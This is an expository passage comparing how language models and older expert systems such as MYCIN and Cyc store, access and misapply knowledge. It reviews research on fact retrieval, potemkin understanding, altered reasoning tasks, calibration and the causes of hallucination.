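A model may have learned its answer to "Where was Abraham Lincoln born?" from a biography or from a quiz page that contained the same question. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) ruled out the second source by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and place of work. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the same questions about the other half.

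When each person had only one biography, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. Training a larger model for longer did not solve this. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent.

Allen-Zhu and Li found the reason by training simple classifiers to read facts from the network's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2 per cent of the time until just before the employer's name was due. The model had in effect learned that whoever was born on this date, in this city, and studied this subject at this university works at Meta. A question that gave only the person's name left out the details that the model had linked to the employer. With five varied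 biographies per person, the classifiers could read nearly every fact as soon as the person's name was complete.

MYCIN had a similar problem with its alcoholism rule, where the order of the conditions contained a strategy that the program could not use anywhere else. In both systems, the knowledge could only be used within a particular sequence. MYCIN's builders had to take the rule apart by hand to fix this, whereas more varied training text was enough to fix it in the language model.

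Models can also learn usable facts more easily from real training text than from a single biography, because websites describe famous people in many ways. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies of some people raised accuracy for others who had only one. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of biographies and cites evidence that small models trained on them store and use facts much as large ones do. The facts that a real model is most likely to store but be unable to use are therefore those that appear in a few documents with nearly identical wording.

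### Answering a question about a fact

Using a fact takes more than retrieving it. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) took models that could state the birth date and main subject of nearly everyone in their training data, and trained them to answer simple questions about those facts, such as whether Anya was born in an even-numbered month, or in a later month than Sabrina. They also gave each of 100 university subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, and asked the models which of two people had the luckier subject, and by how much. Comparing two people requires the model to combine two facts that it learned separately.

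In one condition the model answered immediately, and in the other it wrote out the relevant facts, for example "October; September", before answering. The model was trained on questions about 50,000 people, and the table shows its accuracy on people who were not in those training questions.

| Question | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
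| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Whose subject is luckier? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how much is it luckier? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

Allen-Zhu and Li say that language models fail at such tasks without the written step. The top row supports a weaker claim, since the model did eventually learn to sort the twelve months into odd and even, though it needed tens of thousands of examples. The comparisons of subjects support the original claim much better. A model that wrote the subjects down first had clearly learned the scores, but a model that answered directly barely beat guessing, even after 2.5 million examples in a larger experiment. Practice at writing out the facts did not help when the model later had to answer directly.

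GPT-4 showed a similar weakness in 2023. It could state celebrities' birth dates almost perfectly, but when it had to answer immediately which of two celebrities was born earlier, it was right 71.1 per cent of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3 per cent for people born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same kind of error in GPT-4 and Llama 3 in May 2024.

Today's reasoning models normally write intermediate steps before they answer, so the last column of the table is a better guide to their performance on these questions. The limitation may remain whenever a model answers immediately or doesn't write down the relevant fact.

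Written steps help less with reversal, because the model would have to write the fact it cannot recall. GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9 per cent of the time, but the previous sentence only 0.8 per cent. With the Bible, however, it could find the previous verse by writing down the current verse's number, subtracting one, and reciting the verse with that number. This works because Bibles print a number beside every verse, so the model had learned to go from text to number and from number to text.

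### When the fact is in the prompt

The reversal curse almost disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 three worked examples, then gave it a sentence such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and asked the reverse question. Every model size answered correctly at least 96 per cent of the time, and most scored 100 per cent. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li note that GPT-4 can tell whether the sum of two small numbers in a prompt is even without writing the sum down, but struggles with equally simple questions about dates it has memorised.

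So the models can perform the inference, but they struggle when the fact exists only in their weights. The steps of retrieval may explain why. Attention can use a fact in the prompt from the first layer, but it can use a stored fact only after the middle layers have recalled it, which leaves fewer layers to process it. Writing the fact down puts it in the prompt, so the network can process it from the first layer.

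Unlike an expert system, a language model can use a new reason given during a conversation. Its developers can also connect it to a search engine or a set of documents that supplies the relevant text. A physician could not have improved MYCIN's advice by typing that tetracycline only stains teeth. The program accepted answers to its own questions, but it could not use a new reason until somebody turned it into rules.

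This result also complicates Karp and Wilkins's view that expert systems failed because they lacked knowledge in general. The invented biographies gave the models all the knowledge they needed, but the models still failed. Adding the fact to the prompt fixed the failure, even though training had already supplied that fact. Language models can therefore fail because they cannot access knowledge they already have.

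Someone still has to realise which fact to supply. In the experiments, the researchers knew that the birth month mattered and included it in the prompt. A physician with an unusual case may not know which background fact is relevant, and that is when she most needs the system to find it. If the model doesn't retrieve that fact on its own, its ability to use facts from the prompt won't help her.

### Potemkin understanding

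A model could handle general concepts well even if it does badly with facts about people, which are simple links between two things. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested concepts. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then failed to complete a poem in that scheme. When asked whether its own words rhymed, it answered correctly that they did not.

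People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so examiners can choose a few questions that only someone who understands it would answer correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still get other cases wrong. They call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly hid the absence of real villages.

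In their main test, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to classify examples, produce examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The potemkin rate, which is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly, was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both producing and editing.

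Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that guessing, which is wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question, would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified roughly 28 per cent of the examples. The other two figures are ordinary error rates.

A second test measured incoherence. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged, in a separate query, whether it was an example. The average score was 0.22 on the same doubled scale, so the models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time. In a third, automated test, a model wrote and answered new questions about a concept, then graded its own answers along with some deliberately wrong ones. The doubled error rate was 0.62, which Mancoridis and colleagues consider a lower bound because a model may approve its own mistakes.

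There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers. Reciting a definition is weak evidence of understanding, since plenty of students can recite one that they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this and also required correct answers to some classification questions, but performance on further questions improved only modestly. To address whether the tasks were too hard, they gave examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make, but scores from people who took the same test would have been more convincing. Some of the psychology examples were posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they are overreacting, and experts could reasonably disagree about which bias, if any, a post shows.

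The two automatic measures also rank the models very differently. GPT-4o had the highest incoherence score, 0.64, but one of the lower rates on the self-grading test, 0.46. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.09 for incoherence and 0.86 on the self-grading test. If both tests measured the same defect in how models represent concepts, the rankings should agree more closely. The self-grading test probably also picks up grading errors. In one published example, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then did not accept its own answer.

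These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the rates do not describe the models of late 2026. The early reasoning models in the study give mixed evidence about the trend. OpenAI's o3-mini was almost perfectly coherent, with an incoherence score of 0.03, but scored 0.66 on the self-grading test. DeepSeek-R1 was slightly better than average at classification but worse than average at editing, where its potemkin rate was 0.52.

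It is also unclear whether these errors are failures of access, like most of those above. The classification question asked whether an example fitted a named concept but did not repeat the definition. A useful follow-up would include the model's own correct definition with each example. If the errors disappeared, the model would have had the concept but failed to use it. If they remained, the model would be unable to apply a definition even when it was in the prompt, which is a more serious defect.

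Compiled knowledge fails in almost the opposite way to potemkin understanding, where a model can explain a rule and then misapply it. MYCIN correctly applied its rule against giving tetracycline to nearly every child, but could not have explained the rule. A student who perfectly recites how tetracycline harms children's bones and teeth may still prescribe it to a six-year-old with a mild infection, and an examiner who had heard only the recitation would have no reason to expect that mistake.

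## What happens on cases unlike the familiar ones

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes a hypothetical program for diagnosing skin diseases. Given a description of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, the program diagnoses measles. Its rules about spots may work well for patients, but it has no rule that cars don't catch diseases, because nobody expected it to need one.

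### The plateau and its edge

The car is an invented example, but Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum both knew such programs well. Feigenbaum had helped build DENDRAL, an early system that worked out the structure of molecules. They wrote that expert systems work on a "high plateau of knowledge and competence" until they reach the limit of their knowledge, where they "fall off precipitously to levels of ultimate incompetence". Lenat and Feigenbaum published the passage in 1987, though Rogers and Luccioni word it differently and date it to 1981.

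Expert systems fail abruptly on unfamiliar cases partly because of how builders added knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that many useful tasks need only 50 to 1,000 rules to reach the level of an ordinary practitioner, and about as many again to cover most of the rare cases. After that, each new rule helps less often. A rule that only living things get diseases would hardly ever change a diagnosis in a clinic, so a builder working through clinical cases had little reason to add it.

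Builders also simplified their descriptions of the world to keep their programs fast. Suppose a program schedules work on a factory's milling machines, and somebody drills a hole through the base plate of one of them. Most people would see that the machine can still handle large parts but that small ones might fall through the hole. A typical expert system could not work this out, because it described the machine at a single level of detail that didn't include holes.

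Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that people also do worse on unfamiliar cases, but that they can handle a broader range of cases and their performance declines more gradually. An engineer who has to repair an unfamiliar circuit can use general electronics, a handbook on the components, or her experience of the manufacturer's other products. If those fail, she can picture the current as water and look for a leak, or switch the device off and on again. Each of these is less powerful than knowing the circuit, but she always has something to try.

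The *Breadth Hypothesis* holds that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations often requires a problem solver to fall back on increasingly general knowledge, or to draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) give the example of a doctor who has run out of ideas and thinks of treatment as warfare. Bacteria become enemy soldiers and drugs become weapons, so a military tactic such as containing an invasion may suggest a medical one. Analogies can also mislead, as when a child asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car.

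Lenat and Feigenbaum called this idea a hypothesis rather than a principle because, they admitted, they had less evidence for it than for their claim that expert performance depends on specific knowledge. Under this hypothesis, a system needs both broad knowledge and a way to find the relevant part of it when its usual methods fail.

### What became of Cyc

Douglas Lenat spent the rest of his career trying to meet the first requirement. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that encyclopedias leave out because readers already know it, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once.

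*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff found these facts. They looked through ordinary texts for places where a writer had relied on the reader's knowledge. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. A reader needs to know that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but not heads. Before entering such a fact by hand, the staff made it as general as they could. For example, "different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts".

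Cyc could then combine these facts to infer that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is probably smiling. People love their children, a daughter is a child, a first step is an achievement, and people are happy when someone they love achieves something. Each premise is true only by default, so together they strongly support the conclusion but don't prove it. Cyc could print the whole chain of reasoning when a user asked why.

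The table compares what the 1987 paper predicted such a project would take with the outcome. The final cost figure is from Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a critical history, and the other outcomes are from Lenat and Marcus.

| | Forecast in 1987 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 10 years | About 40 years |
| Labour | About 200 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | $200 million |
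| Size | Under 1 million frames | Tens of millions of assertions |

The entries in the last row are not directly comparable, because a frame is a bundle of facts about one concept. But the labour was ten times the forecast, and the benefits Lenat expected did not follow. He had planned hand-coding as only the first stage. Once Cyc knew enough, it would learn faster by reading and eventually make its own discoveries. *CYC*, a later progress article, reported about a million hand-written axioms after a person-century of work. By 2016 a company called Lucid was selling the technology, and according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), it was helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Liu concludes that the project failed and that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

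Other writers are kinder to Lenat's project, Cyc. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, presents Lenat as a pioneer while acknowledging that many people dismiss Cyc. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, say that a comprehensive, multi-purpose store of knowledge remains a goal in the field.

Cyc's history shows that writing down common sense by hand was far harder than Lenat expected, but it is poor evidence about the Breadth Hypothesis. A good test would connect an expert system to Cyc and measure whether the system then handled drilled base plates and spotted cars better. Lenat's company, Cycorp, released a free version of Cyc to outside researchers in 2006 but kept the inference engine's code private. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that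 Cyc may have had so little influence on other researchers because it was a closed system.

### Breadth without hand-coding

Lenat and Feigenbaum did not think a program could acquire its first large stock of knowledge by learning. They mocked colleagues who hoped for something more elegant than hand-coding, attributing to them wishes such as "If only our neural net were big enough." Language models have since acquired very broad knowledge in roughly that way. They are a better test of the Breadth Hypothesis than Cyc was, because they meet its first requirement and researchers can see what happens on unfamiliar cases.

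Although Rogers and Luccioni think the steep drop in performance has gone, they cite a 2022 evaluation of 30 models in which small changes to a prompt's format or examples significantly affected every model. They also quote François Chollet, who wrote in 2019 that deep-learning systems fail when a situation differs even slightly from the training data or from their designers' assumptions. On this view, failures are now scattered throughout a subject rather than concentrated at its edge, and a user may cause one by rewording a question.

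Brachman and Levesque concentrate on the second requirement. They define common sense as the ability to use ordinary, everyday knowledge effectively to achieve practical goals, and they complain that AI researchers have mostly worked on the knowledge and neglected its use. They compare Cyc to a calculator because a person had to choose the question, supply the context and decide what to do with the answer. In their account, people get through much of the day by routine and use common sense when something unusual interrupts it. A system with this ability must notice that a case is unusual before it can look for another way to handle it.

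Experiments that change one thing in a task models do well can help show whether a model has a general procedure or only a link between a familiar kind of question and a familiar kind of answer. A model that detects the change and has a general procedure should do about as well as before, while a model that has only the link should give the familiar answer.

### Changing one thing about a familiar task

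In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) paired each of 11 tasks with a version that changes an assumption. One task was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine. In ordinary arithmetic 36 + 45 = 81, but in base 9 it is 82, because 6 + 5 leaves 2 and carries 1. In another task, the model had to predict the output of programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that models understood the new assumption.

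GPT-4 and the other models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. Rogers and Luccioni take failures like these to suggest that a model's success rests on a narrow shortcut rather than the general principle. The results support a weaker conclusion, because a model with only a shortcut for base 10 would get base 9 wrong nearly every time there was a carry. Intermediate scores suggest that the model either carries out a general procedure unreliably or has several narrow procedures that cover part of the new task. Most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, though with time and paper they could check their work.

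A cipher provides a cleaner test, because an unfamiliar message need not be harder to decode than a familiar one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding means moving each letter back by the same number of places, whatever the message. GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was improbable. A program that only shifted letters would be equally accurate on both, so GPT-4 was apparently relying partly on how probable the words were.

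No expert system of MYCIN's type would fail like this, because whether a rule applies doesn't depend on how often its conclusion appears in print. But a language model's tendency to favor common wording is also helpful. Someone who guesses the missing words in a smudged letter from what people usually write will be right more often than someone who considers only the ink. The tendency becomes a fault when the task calls for exact copying.

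In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it still did better when the answer was probable than when it was improbable.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned grade-school maths problems into templates so that they could change the names and numbers without changing the method. Scores varied from one set of numbers to another, and most models did somewhat worse than on the original, public problems. Accuracy fell much further, by up to 65 per cent, when the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days and five of them are smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

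The two parts of this study deserve different weight. When only the numbers changed, the strongest models lost little accuracy, and the loss could partly reflect harder sums or chance. The irrelevant sentence had a much larger effect, but that effect can be interpreted in more than one way. Schoolbook problems rarely include details that the pupil should ignore, so subtracting the five small kiwis might be a reasonable guess about what the examiner wants. It is still an odd guess, because small kiwis count towards the total. The models applied what they had learned about typical maths problems to a case where briefly considering the situation described would have corrected the mistake.

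### The puzzle dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested ordinary and reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, that could be made larger without changing the rules. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium ones, but both scored close to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less before answering, even though they had room for more. Scores on the Tower of Hanoi still collapsed when the models were given the correct method.

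Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the study had partly measured something other than reasoning. The solution to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles in length with each added disc, so the full list of moves for a large puzzle may not fit in the longest answer a model can give. Some answers included a note that the list was being cut short for this reason. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. In these puzzles, several pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who can be left with whom, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The study counted failure to solve these puzzles as an error. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, instead of all 32,767 moves, they succeeded.

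These objections remove some of the evidence, but not all of it. Models already had trouble with the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, where the solution has 255 moves and fits easily within their output limit. And a model can write the program without understanding the puzzle, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

The original study contains a more informative comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, with near-perfect accuracy, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the internet contains few worked examples of the larger river crossings. If so, the model's success depended more on how familiar a puzzle was than on how long it was. But the puzzles also differ in structure. A player can solve the Tower of Hanoi by repeating a simple pattern, whereas a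 river crossing requires looking ahead and sometimes taking people back to the side they came from. Separating these explanations would require a familiar and an unfamiliar puzzle with the same structure.

### Goats after the apocalypse

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes. One contains a car and the others contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other boxes to reveal a goat, then lets her switch to the remaining box. She should switch, because her first choice had a 1/3 chance of being right, so the remaining box has a 2/3 chance of holding the car.

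In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, wanted to know whether the models had become better at reasoning or had absorbed the discussion of Fraser's example, so they invented a new puzzle. After the apocalypse, the few survivors play the game with a car and two goats. The contestant picks box A, the host shows a goat in box C, and the model is asked whether the contestant should change.

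A survivor may well prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car without petrol. If so, she should keep her original box, which has a 2/3 chance of containing a goat. In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave the question to 20 language models, including reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. All 20 answers recommended switching to box B, and none took into account that the goat might now be the better prize. Claude's answer referred to "a post-apocalyptic world with limited resources" and then stated that the maths was the same.

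Ten people gave usable answers, and all ten mentioned the value of the goat. One chose box C, where the goat was already visible, which is the best answer if the rules allow it. People did less well on the probabilities, and two thought the remaining boxes were equally likely to hold the car. The models did the standard calculation correctly but didn't recognize why a different one was needed.

The comparison is not quite fair. Collins and Thorne explained the original problem and its solution to the people, but not the models, before asking the new question, which would lead anyone to wonder what the apocalypse had changed. They also discarded four of the 14 human replies, two because they gave no explanation and two because they argued with the standard solution. The 20 models were not independent either, since several were versions of ChatGPT or Gemini. And a model that treats the apocalypse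 as irrelevant might be following a sensible convention that the car is always the prize in such puzzles. Collins and Thorne could easily have tested this by giving the models the same introduction as the people.

Collins and Thorne also discuss *overshadowing*, in which a model gives a standard answer because so much text repeats it, even when the question rules it out. Their examples come from Nikhil Anand. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a box may or may not have died, depending on whether an atom decays. Anand told GPT-4o that the cat was already dead when it went into the box, and asked for the probability that it would be alive a day later. The model answered 50 per cent. He then asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat, in a boat that holds the farmer and one animal. GPT-4o described several crossings, as if the wolf and the cabbage of the traditional riddle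 were still there.

These errors resemble the measles diagnosis, since in each case a few matching features trigger a familiar answer. But the skin-disease program had no information about cars, so it could not have done better. GPT-4o's prompt included the word "dead", and the model could certainly have said that dead cats stay dead. Its mistake occurred close to one of the most familiar problems in its training, where Lenat and Feigenbaum's picture would put the middle of the plateau. More training text about Schrödinger's cat might make this mistake more likely.

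The Breadth Hypothesis seems incomplete for language models. Broad knowledge removed many of the absurdities that Lenat and Feigenbaum worried about, but it did not ensure that a model would use that knowledge when a familiar-looking question called for it. Brachman and Levesque said this part of common sense was missing.

### A wider plateau or a gentler slope

All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models do far better on at least some unfamiliar tasks. The biggest improvement is on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation that continues work Chollet began. It is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16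 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

The September figure of 62.7 per cent is for the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game and carries out its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which let it use OpenAI's own features for managing what it keeps in view during a long game. The foundation uses the Standard score to compare Astra with other models. Both scores belong to the same model, so additional training cannot account for the 37-point gap. Many of Astra's failures on the Standard harness must have come from losing track of the game rather than from an inability to work out its rules.

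The rise in scores since March could mean that models have become better at handling cases unlike those in their training, or that their training now covers more cases. In Lenat and Feigenbaum's picture, the first change would make the slope at the edge of the plateau gentler, and the second would make the plateau wider. Either would raise the score on any fixed test, so a higher score cannot show which has happened.

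Collins and Thorne argue that models often seem to become cleverer because people have written down more solutions or because developers have corrected particular errors by hand. They accept that better designs and training also help. But they expect models to fail again whenever someone asks a kind of question that nobody has discussed. They predict that models will handle the question about post-apocalyptic goats within a year or two because people will have discussed their paper by then.

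This prediction is a poor test of their theory, because a model that had learned to reason better would also start to notice the goats. One of their own observations is evidence against the theory. After ChatGPT had learned to deal with glass doors, Collins tried a version with opaque doors in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Online discussion of glass doors probably didn't cover this case, and Collins and Thorne admit that the model's success "remains a puzzle". The simplest explanation is that the model had learned something more general, such as to check whether the contestant has any clue about where the goats are.

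ARC-AGI-3 also counts against the crudest version of the coverage theory, that models succeed by memorising solutions. The foundation keeps the games it uses for verified scores private, so a model is unlikely to have memorised their solutions. A subtler version could still be true, because developers knew what the test was like from March onwards and could have trained models on thousands of similar games. This training might make a model very good at small puzzle games without making it any better at coping with a new kind of tax form.

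Some experiments could separate the explanations:

- Researchers could write a large set of altered problems, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. If later models improved only on the published half, coverage would be the likely cause. Equal improvement on both halves would show that the models had learned more than those particular answers.
- They could repeat the cipher experiment on each new model. Wider coverage of ciphers might raise all the scores but leave a gap between probable and improbable messages. If models had learned to carry out the procedure whatever the message, the gap should close.
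- They could train small models from scratch on data from which they had removed every example of a certain kind of problem. This gives the most control, as it did with the invented biographies, but the result might not apply to the largest models.
- They could train a model on altered puzzles and test it on something that is not a puzzle, such as a tenancy agreement with one unusual clause. A general habit of checking for odd details should carry over.

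The last experiment matters most, because the distinction blurs within a single kind of task. A model that has seen ten thousand altered riddles and then solves a new one has generalised, but not far. People learn in the same way. An experienced doctor recognises more cases than a student does, and she has also learned what to do when she doesn't recognise one. Whether language models have made both kinds of progress depends on how far their new abilities extend, which is hard to judge from the published scores. The limited evidence suggests that they have made some of each. This fits the results for o1, which improved most on rare versions of tasks but still did worse when the answer was improbable.

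### Whether the edge still matters

A language model that could handle nearly everything people ask would be extremely useful even if it failed badly on the rest, so those failures might not matter. Lenat and Feigenbaum would have had some sympathy with this argument, because they thought human knowledge was finite and surprisingly small, at about a million concepts.

People use a system more as it improves, so the number of failures can rise even as the failure rate falls. Suppose an early system answers 1,000 questions a week and fails on one in ten, which makes 100 failures. A later system fails on only one question in 1,000, but people trust it with a million questions a week, so it fails 1,000 times. Users of the later system are probably also less likely to check its answers.

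New cases also keep arising because, as Rogers and Luccioni point out, topics, facts and ways of speaking change after a model is trained. Collins and Thorne add that new knowledge often exists in conversation before anyone writes it down. They describe the early days of a type of carbon-dioxide laser, when scientists who worked from the circuit diagram usually put a heavy capacitor on the bench, where it seemed to belong, and their lasers did not work. Groups who had spent time with the owners of a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode, which kept the connecting wire short. The short wire mattered because a long one resists rapid changes in current, but many of the people who copied the arrangement did not know that at first. A model trained on the published diagrams could not have learned the trick and would have given scientists the wrong advice.

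Failures also affect some people more than others. Requests about common problems in widely used languages are near the centre of the training distribution, but some people's requests are always close to its edge. Rogers and Luccioni give the example of asylum seekers whose claims may fail because of errors in machine translation. Average scores could rise for years without the models getting much better for people in this position.

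A system's limits are easier to work around when people can see them. A physician could quickly learn that MYCIN dealt with meningitis and blood infections, and avoid asking it about anything else. A language model's limits don't follow the boundaries between subjects. Someone who had watched Claude 3.7 Sonnet complete 31 moves of one puzzle would have had no reason to expect it to fail at 11 moves of another.

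## Whether the systems recognise their limits and explain their answers

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described two ways MYCIN failed. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then. When a physician entered a bacterium MYCIN had no entry for, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it returned "unrecognized response".

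### The cholera prescription

The second failure is easy to see because MYCIN compared each typed answer with a list of acceptable values for that question. MYCIN was finished before researchers understood Legionnaires' disease, so the bacterium that causes it was not on the list. The check only tested whether the word was on the list, so a misspelt name would presumably have failed too.

The cholera bacterium was on the list, so the consultation continued as usual and ended with a drug that acts on that organism. To detect the problem, MYCIN would have needed to represent what was about to happen to the patient. According to McCarthy, it could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. He adds in *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the lecture, that MYCIN did not predict what a treatment would do. A cholera patient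 dies from losing fluid while the antibiotic is still working, and McCarthy considered it a major unsolved problem to represent two simultaneous processes conveniently.

Certainty factors could not have given a warning either. They measured the evidence for conclusions such as which organism was present, and a physician who reported cholera had already identified the organism.

Cholera was outside MYCIN's field, and McCarthy expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea also needed treatment. When he asked experts whether someone should sell MYCIN to doctors on cassettes, some had no objection as long as somebody kept it up to date. Others thought it was unusable outside experiments because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limits. The two groups disagreed about whether they could rely on the user to know those limits.

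### Confidence and calibration

A language model would very likely mention fluids, because texts about cholera do. But it has no list of acceptable inputs. It splits an unfamiliar name into familiar tokens and usually continues with a fluent answer. In November 2025 researchers asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude invented a closed-end fund, and DeepSeek invented a "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

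A model could still be useful if its confidence showed which answers to doubt. A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with 90 per cent confidence and 50 with 60 per cent. A calibrated model would get about 45 of the first group and 30 of the second right. If it gets only 35 and 20 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points in both groups.

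A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone decide which answers to check. The calibrated model in this example got 75 answers right. Another model that got 75 right and reported 75 per cent confidence every time would also be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made them less accurate and less well calibrated. On open questions, the models could propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was correct. Such estimates were harder because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, but including several of their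 other attempts in the prompt helped.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia, a model could partly distinguish the maths and programming questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. This is a serious weakness, because people most need a warning when a question is unfamiliar to the model. To test whether the models had learned only which questions are hard for everyone, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, which suggests a small amount of self-knowledge.

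These models are now several generations old. The experiments showed that a network can contain usable information about its own uncertainty, but a chatbot may still not express that uncertainty in its answer.

### Why training and grading reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a two-part explanation. They first show that a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, will produce some false statements even if its training text contains none.

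Their proof uses a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones chosen at random. Let |V| be the number of possible valid statements and |E| the number of possible false ones. The test counts the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. Then

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

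The last term, δ, measures miscalibration and is normally small in a base model. The factor of two comes from the design of the test. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but a model that wrongly accepts the statement generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. The other terms allow for valid statements that the model wrongly rejects.

The result matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A person's birthday, for example, could be any of 365 dates, and nothing else about the person reveals which. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Errors are rare in spelling, because it follows patterns, and about national capitals, because they appear many times in the training text.

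A base model can be well calibrated and still hallucinate. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it may correctly spread its probability over the whole year. But it has to output one date to complete the sentence, and a reader who sees "3 July" can't tell that the other dates were about equally probable.

A system that never hallucinates is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Much like MYCIN's list of organisms, such a system would reliably recognise unknown names but be useless for most questions. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain.

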